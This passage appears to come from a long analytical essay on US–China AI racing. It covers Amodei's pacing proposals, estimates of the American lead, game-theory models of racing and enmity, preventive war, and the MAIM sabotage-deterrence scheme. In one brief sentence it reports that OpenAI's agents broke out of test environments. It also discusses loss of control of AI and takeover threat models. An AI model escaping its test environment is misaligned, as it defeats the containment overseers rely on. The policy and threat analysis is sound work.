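Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with employee-level access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Until that last step succeeds, according to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Communist Party. Those projects would run alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If the projects avoided disaster, Amodei adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

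Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that AI will obey governments. Amodei does allow for both possibilities in that passage, since he thinks a Chinese project might either lose control of its AI or keep control and dominate others. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks which lead matters. The country with the best model may not have the most factories, energy or trained engineers, and its model may top a leaderboard only until the next release.

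Anthropic also gives a reason for wanting democracies to be first that does not depend on military conquest. It argues that the political systems where people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. This is easier to believe than a permanent victory, but it justifies much less risk because other countries can change rules and norms later.

### How much of the lead is there to spend?

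On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted coordination with China on safety while the United States kept its export controls. He also proposed American legislation to require risk assessments and outside tests, and to limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones.

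In the essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had made a concrete sacrifice by postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks and that no safety incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

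If each week of delay shortened the American lead by a week, a six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of it. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates a far smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most progress toward those capabilities does too.

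On this estimate, the delay reduces the American lead by less than 2%, but it also gives the world only a few more days to prepare for dangerous AI. The delay's value depends on what Anthropic does in the six weeks before training begins. Better security could protect far more than two or three days of lead, because a thief who copied the finished model could wipe out months of it.

The delay is also weak evidence of how much of its lead the United States can safely give up. The national lead is measured from whichever American company is ahead, and Anthropic's competitors did not have to wait. Anthropic may have lost some ground to OpenAI with almost no effect on the country's lead over China.

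Amodei suggests an industry-wide rule that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland projects that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China did not slow down as well, a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

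A lead on this scale seems too short for what Amodei wants, judging by his own figures. In September he wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In November he described a lead of 6 to 12 months, so even using up the whole lead would add at most one year. The lead Aschenbrenner called healthy was two years. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, and concludes that it probably also requires an agreement with China.

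### Months of research or stocks of chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack argues that months are the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Extra computing power lets a country run more experiments and more AI researchers, although doubling it does not double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI.

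Suppose, for example, that China is nine months behind and that dangerous AI is a year away if the United States works at full speed. If Chinese research runs at the slower rate, China needs nine months to reach today's American level and almost 23 more to cover the remaining distance. The United States could then take nearly 32 months instead of 12 without finishing second, a gain of almost 20 months, which is more than twice its initial lead.

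The result depends on China having to do its own research. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and spies can steal a model's weights or the ideas behind it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight in these ways, and says leading companies are not on course to keep out a determined state. A government that plans to use up its lead gradually therefore needs to protect it first. China might also pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or obtain more chips if export controls failed.

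Parrack adds that a country can use its chips to run AI as well as to improve it. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for other uses, including defence. It would then be less dangerous if Chinese models became as good as American ones. But the extra computing power would not protect the United States if a slightly better Chinese model could disable American systems before anyone could respond.

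### Whether the leader would slow down

Even if the United States has enough of a lead over China to slow down, American companies may be unwilling to do so because they also compete with each other. A company that slows down alone can lose its customers long before the country loses its lead. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he says some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help.

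In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. He also argues that its attempt to lead on safety encourages other companies to race to superintelligence.

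Some evidence does suggest that AI companies will restrain themselves. Anthropic delayed its training run although no incident had forced it to, and Parrack notes that OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release. OpenAI did so after its agents had broken out of test environments and after safety concerns about the new model, so its restraint is weaker evidence of what companies will do while everything seems to be going well. Amodei proposes legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases.

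Official statements have put far more weight on winning. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. *Winning the Race*, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, called for unquestioned and unchallenged American dominance in technology. It mostly defined winning as having the largest AI industry and setting the world's standards. Its plan to export American AI to allies resembles Amodei's offer to friendly countries, but it did not describe a later bargain with China.

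The statements from 2026 are more mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they created but also thought it important to stay ahead. Yet in his second essay, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends outside evaluators across the industry.

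Fear of a rival can make a leader unwilling to slow down. Giving up a month of lead makes losing control of AI less likely but a Chinese victory somewhat more likely, so a leader who feared a permanent Chinese victory enough would refuse, even for a large gain in safety. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on leaders who fear China enough to build a long lead, but fear losing control of AI enough to give up part of it. Work on security can avoid this trade-off because it can make both disasters less likely.

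### Is China racing?

Both plans assume a rival that would take the lead if America slowed down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach superintelligence first, and warned that American talk of a race might persuade it to start. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not yet appear determined to race. The AI+ Initiative and China's smaller stock of computing power fit that view.

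The scarcity of chips is weak evidence about China's intentions, because American export controls helped to cause it. Chinese companies have also stated larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that the model was helping the company quickly catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

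These facts could mean that China's companies want AGI while its government mainly wants useful technology, or that the government is keeping quiet until it can compete. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If Anthropic is right, those companies partly depend on American progress, and an American slowdown would slow them too. But a company that has nearly caught up by copying may then be able to take the lead through its own research, especially if AI does much of that research.

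The Manhattan Project is a warning against assuming the worst about a rival for too long. But it was secret and gave Germany little to react to, while the United States is announcing its AI race in public. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing superintelligence as a matter of national security makes the dangerous contest Aschenbrenner predicts more likely, because it leads governments to turn to military strength and deterrence instead of treating AI as a threat to everyone.

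Aschenbrenner could answer that a technology this powerful would attract Beijing's attention whatever Americans wrote about it. Chinese officials do read what Americans write, though. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to coordinate with China and to keep powerful chips from it. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that within two days of the essay's publication, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof" that America was seeking technological hegemony. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Export controls may well give the United States more time, but they also make an American offer of joint restraint harder for China to believe.

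Lifland would test China's intentions before assuming that it will race. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Aschenbrenner would reverse the order and make China an offer only after victory was certain. But the New START treaty took about a year to negotiate, so if China kept working during similar talks on AI, an American lead of 6 to 12 months could be gone before anyone signed.

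## Models of an AI race in which each side fears the other's victory

Whether a state should race before it negotiates depends partly on how each government would act if it feared the other's victory. Several researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models leave out nearly everything about the two countries, but we can use them to calculate how a greater fear of losing changes a state's best choice.

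### Enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

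A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(2*e*) if *µ* is less than 2*e*, and complete safety otherwise. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(2*e*) in the first case and zero in the second.

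Suppose *µ* is 0.5. If enmity is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75%. If enmity is 0.5, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If enmity is 0.25 or less, both choose complete safety.

Fear of the rival lowers safety because it makes winning more valuable. Suppose two teams each have an enmity of 1 and a safety level of 0.25. If one of them lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by two percentage points. Winning is worth 0.25 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team wants to change. With an enmity of 0.5, the same cut would gain only 0.0025, and both teams would take more care.

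The race becomes more dangerous if teams know how capable they are. These are the probabilities of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 83% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 83% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. The weaker team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would leave it with less than a 20% chance of success. It values the rival's success half as much as its own, so it prefers a 40% chance that the rival succeeds and accepts defeat. If enmity were 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of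 only 0.2.

This resembles Aschenbrenner and Amodei's plan to use a lead to make AI safer. In the model, the leader can be more careful if the follower fears the leader's victory less. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs might therefore make the race safer, but only if China believed it during the race.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk of disaster. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the probability of disaster in the example would be 90%.

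### When the rival's victory is worse than a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but they leave such cases for others to study. If their formula for teams that know nobody's capability is extended to these cases, with *µ* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 87.5% when enmity is 2 and 97.5% when it is 10.

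A suffering-focused player could have an enmity this high without hating anyone. Enmity is the gap in value between a player's own victory and its rival's, divided by the gap between its own victory and a disaster. Suppose a player scores its own victory at 0, because it would cause no great harm, and the rival's cruel and permanent regime at −100. If a disaster means quick extinction and scores −10, the player's enmity is 10. If a disaster means an uncontrolled AI that causes even more suffering than the rival would, and scores −200, the player's enmity is 0.5. Concern about suffering makes this player reckless only if it expects the rival to cause much more suffering than an uncontrolled AI would.

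Very high enmity also undermines agreements on safety. If two equally matched teams took complete precautions, each would be equally likely to see its own success, worth 1, or its rival's, worth 1 − *e*. The average is 1 − *e*/2, which is worse than certain disaster if enmity is above 2. Such teams would reject a deal that made both projects safer, because it would also make the rival more likely to succeed. They might still accept a deal under which neither could win, but the model excludes that option by assuming that somebody always builds the AI.

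Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They reason that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. But a state with an enmity above 1 would prefer that outcome to a rival's success, so it would have a reason to keep its solutions secret.

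### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) model states that can choose not to build superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who believes both should consider a race extremely dangerous.

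A race could provoke a preventive attack. It also makes loss of control more likely. A superintelligence would probably have to improve very fast to overpower every army and every other advanced AI system, which would leave researchers the least time to develop ways to control it.

Advocates of racing say least about the danger to the winner's own political system. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore win a race against China that it entered to protect democracy, then permanently lose its own democracy in a domestic takeover.

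These dangers are not always enough to stop a state from racing. Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese military superiority as bad as loss of control, it will build one. But if an agreement could cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the United States would not build one.

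An AI race in which each side fears the other's victory has been modeled as a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to race. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side would race if it were sure the other would hold back.

### How confident a state must be

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with scores. Each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

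Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A state therefore does better on average by holding back if *q* is above one-ninth, or only about 11%.

If the rival holds back, a state gains 8 points by holding back instead of racing. If the rival races, a state loses 1 point by holding back. The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, or 1/(1 + 8).

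Katzke and Futerman conclude that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. This holds for dangers that threaten everyone. Suppose a superintelligence would do 10 points of extra harm to both sides, whoever built it. Mutual restraint would still score 10, but a mutual race would score −9, racing alone −8 and holding back alone −10. The threshold would fall to one in 19, or about 5%.

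A greater fear of defeat makes racing more attractive when the rival is racing. Suppose a state is certain to be defeated if it holds back while its rival races, and has an even chance of defeat if both race. Each extra point of harm from defeat then lowers the state's score by one point if it holds back alone, but by only half a point if both race.

| Extra harm from defeat | Score if both race | Score for holding back alone | Confidence needed |
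|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | −4 | −10 | 43% |
| 100 | −49 | −100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | −499 | −1,000 | 98% |

Mutual restraint is 509 points better than a mutual race in the last row, compared with 9 points in the first, yet a state needs far more confidence to hold back in the last row. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore fails when a greater fear of defeat widens the gap. If the rival races, a state can halve its chance of defeat by racing too, and this is worth more the worse defeat would be.

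The threshold approaches 100% only if a state that races alone is sure to avoid defeat. But a rival that had been holding back might attack the racer or steal its work. If racing alone carried a 10% chance of defeat and mutual restraint carried none, the threshold in the last row would be 82% instead of 98%. Even a state that fears defeat this much could then hold back without being certain that its rival would do the same.

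### Verified restraint

Inspections can give a state enough confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back too. Suppose the state is 60% sure that its rival is holding back but needs to be 86% sure. Inspectors would find a secret project 80% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the state's confidence rises to about 88%, which is enough. A state that needed to be 98% sure would need three clean inspections, if each had an independent chance of finding the project. In practice, a project hidden well enough to escape one inspection would probably escape the next.

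Katzke and Futerman are right that verification can be far from perfect and still make restraint rational. But a state that fears rival lock-in needs much better verification than Katzke and Futerman's scores suggest. Mutual restraint also requires both states to reach their confidence thresholds. If China needs 86% confidence and has only 60%, it will race, and an American government that knows this should race too.

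Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but a state may prefer an arms race to letting a rival see that much. The problem is smaller when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and little else in the economy or armed forces depends on it.

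AI in general fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need conspicuous data centres that a state could keep separate from its armed forces' computers. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Now that AI helps to build its successors, a company's work on its next product may be hard to distinguish from a superintelligence project.

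Inspections might also make the race more dangerous if they revealed how capable each side was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that have this information take greater risks, so if an agreement failed, both sides could be in a more dangerous race than if there had been no inspections. Inspections are safer if they reveal only whether a state is complying.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

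Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the scores they attribute to advocates of racing, and then revise them in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Always races |
| Greater dangers from a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always races |
| Smaller prize for racing alone | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
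| Greater benefits from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

They lower the score for a mutual race because it would leave less time to make AI safe. If development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a government that cannot risk stopping when a system fails one. Other protections, such as new laws, take time however capable the AI becomes.

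They lower the score for racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A decisive strategic advantage might require AI many generations ahead of the rival's, rather than just one. They raise the score for mutual restraint because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI and might reduce the risk of war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after the second revision, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A state would be indifferent only if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the last revision, which assumes that cooperation would work well. Anyone who expects the agreement to break down will dispute that assumption.

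They could have reached a similar result in a way that is harder to dispute. They count the dangers of AI against a mutual race but not against racing alone, although a state that raced alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the score for racing alone from 3 to 2, and mutual restraint stayed at 3, a state should hold back when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. They also suspect that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would count further against racing. They warn that only the order of their scores is meant seriously, so these percentages are illustrations.

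Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a stronger objection, that racing may cause the rival to race. The calculations so far treat the rival's choice as independent of one's own. With their final scores and 10 added points of harm from defeat, as before, mutual restraint scores 5, racing alone 3, a mutual race −4 and holding back alone −10, so a state should normally be at least 75% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. But China might, for example, have a 50% probability of holding back if the United States did, and only 10% if the United States raced. American restraint would then be worth −2.5 and racing −3.3, so the United States should hold back even though it would be only 50% confident that China would do the same.

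### How bad losing is, and when it matters

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, reach a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

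The result is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Otherwise it is a coordination game, in which both can safely choose the slower pace if each trusts the other to do so. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that fails to accelerate has only a 20% chance of winning. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 80, or 24, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from the shared danger is less than 24.

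Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country also benefits from AGI. If being second instead meant subjection, valued at −100, a country would gain 60 by accelerating. Two countries that put the shared danger at 40 could have cooperated when being second was worth 20, but with the value at −100, each would accelerate even if it trusted the other completely.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches the opposite result. It responds to the argument that an AI treaty could work only if the chance of doom, meaning that the winner loses control of its AI, were well above 50%. In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds alone always finishes first. Building alone therefore leads to either victory or doom, so its expected value does not depend on how bad defeat would be.

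A state that trusts its rival should then hold back if the chance of doom is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, both compared with the present. This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold also falls if the state values each additional gain less than the last, because this shrinks *W* relative to *D*.

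The two models differ because they describe different agreements. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries agree only to build AGI more slowly, so each still has an even chance of coming second. A country that fears this enough will cheat to improve its odds. In the essay's model, nobody builds superintelligence, so neither side can lose while the agreement holds. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would have a similar effect, because both countries would get the same AI. For a state that fears rival lock-in, an agreement that removes the contest is therefore easier to keep than one that only slows it.

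Fear of defeat still matters in the essay's model because a state may doubt that its rival will comply. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should be at least 44% confident that its rival will comply before it holds back. That threshold rises to 80% if losing is as bad as doom.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose a pace without knowing when AGI will arrive. Acceleration is then less tempting in any one round, but a country also has to consider what each pace yields before AGI arrives. In one case, being second is worth 20 points, the shared danger subtracts 10, and a country sets its pace once for the whole period. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the slower pace has to yield about 1.6 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance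 is 50%, it has to yield 14 points more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close, and harder still if faster development also attracts more customers and investment, as it seems to now.

All these results depend on scores and probabilities that nobody has measured. The models are most useful for testing an argument, because readers can enter their own figures and see whether their conclusion follows. The models treat each country as a single player with fixed aims, although Chinese and American companies compete with one another and a new president may have different priorities. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives both countries the same values and the same view of the dangers. If one government feared a rival's permanent victory and the other mainly feared losing control of AI, only the first might have a reason to cheat.

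### Preventive war

A state that is losing the race can speed up, steal the leader's work, or attack the leader. According to Katzke and Futerman, the rival can keep pace if the leader's secrets leak, but it has more reason to attack if the leader protects them well. That security may also require the leader to concentrate its work in a few places, which makes it an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and there would be less reason to race against them. The state might hide how close it was to success, but its data centres, energy use and hiring would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. A two-year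 lead like the one Aschenbrenner recommends would rule out the third possibility.

A government might start with cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, rather than nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

Suppose a state expects an 80% chance of permanent defeat. It could cut this to 40% by attacking the leading state's data centres, but with a 10% risk of nuclear war. The attack reduces the expected harm if defeat is more than a quarter as bad as nuclear war. A state that considered the two equally bad would attack even if the risk of nuclear war were almost 40%.

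Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders' disbelief also seems less likely to prevent an attack since the warning in *Qiushi*.

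War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that a government cannot count a rival's AI as it counts missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its weapons. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might let AI decide when to launch them. A race increases these dangers because it leaves governments less time to set up safeguards. A state that races to avoid defeat also risks being overtaken, since at most one side can win.

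*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in the basic model each does better by sabotaging the other. The prospect of pre-emptive strikes or of powerful new weapons makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become worthwhile when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI. Other strategists hope to use the threat of sabotage to deter both a race and a war.

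## Superintelligence Strategy: deterring every bid for dominance by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an alternative to racing and negotiating. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected any great power that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence to disable the rival's project, through anything from covert interference to open attack. If every state knows this, none can expect to finish such a project or has much reason to start one. They called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

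Superintelligence Strategy starts from the same fear as the case for racing, that a rival could win permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state with sole control of superintelligence could build weapons nobody could resist, and they warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Advocates of racing usually consider what one frightened state should do, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider how two frightened states would act toward each other. If the United States fears a Chinese victory enough to race, China may fear an American victory enough to sabotage the American project. Each state's best protection is then to make sure that neither wins.

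Unlike a settlement, the scheme can begin without anyone trusting a rival's promise. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. The ability to sabotage a violator's project would let rivals enforce the halt.

Without such a check, Hendrycks and colleagues warn, fear could lead some officials to revive the Cold War attitude of "better dead than red" and accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, whose limit for the risk of a global catastrophe from the first atomic bomb was three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Other countries would share that risk, so they would have a reason to stop a reckless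 project even if they did not expect its owner to dominate them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop AI slowly, under human supervision, and share the benefits. They say they are not advocating attacks, and they do not want a permanent standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage can prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

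### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it and the state making the threat can tell when that has happened. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), considers meeting these conditions the scheme's biggest weakness. Hendrycks has suggested that states act at the point of an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections a rival would have months to years to do so.

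A state might also approach that point in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with a nuclear strike, which is a single, unmistakable event. Recent AI progress supports their argument, since Amodei could date its acceleration only approximately, to around the summer of 2026.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But an attack on a power grid is rare and plainly hostile, while companies train new AI models all the time. A vague threat against something a rival does routinely is much more likely to lead to an attack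 by mistake.

AI projects are hard to observe, which adds to the danger. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to follow a rival's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular, because a state may need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

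For now, spies can probably learn a good deal about AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most capable states. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM should want companies to stay below level five, so that rivals can monitor their projects and interfere without using missiles. But an American government that wanted to use its lead to work on safety would find it hard to let Chinese intelligence monitor its laboratories while preventing China from copying their models.

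Cheaper training would make projects easier to hide. A reader commenting on Delaney's review estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. States relying on sabotage might therefore have only a few years to negotiate a better arrangement.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can disrupt frontier AI because it depends on enormous data centres and fragile supply chains. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He had criticised the scheme in 2025 with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that a state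 that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not stop them. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a delay useful because the racing state has to spend money on protection and because its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

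A delay lowers the chance of a rival locking in its dominance only if somebody uses the time well, for instance to make AI safer or reach an agreement. If both sides lose six months, the leader is still ahead. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of the proposal suggests that stealing a rival's model could serve the same purpose as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft would probably carry less risk of war than an attack, but it would give another government dangerous AI.

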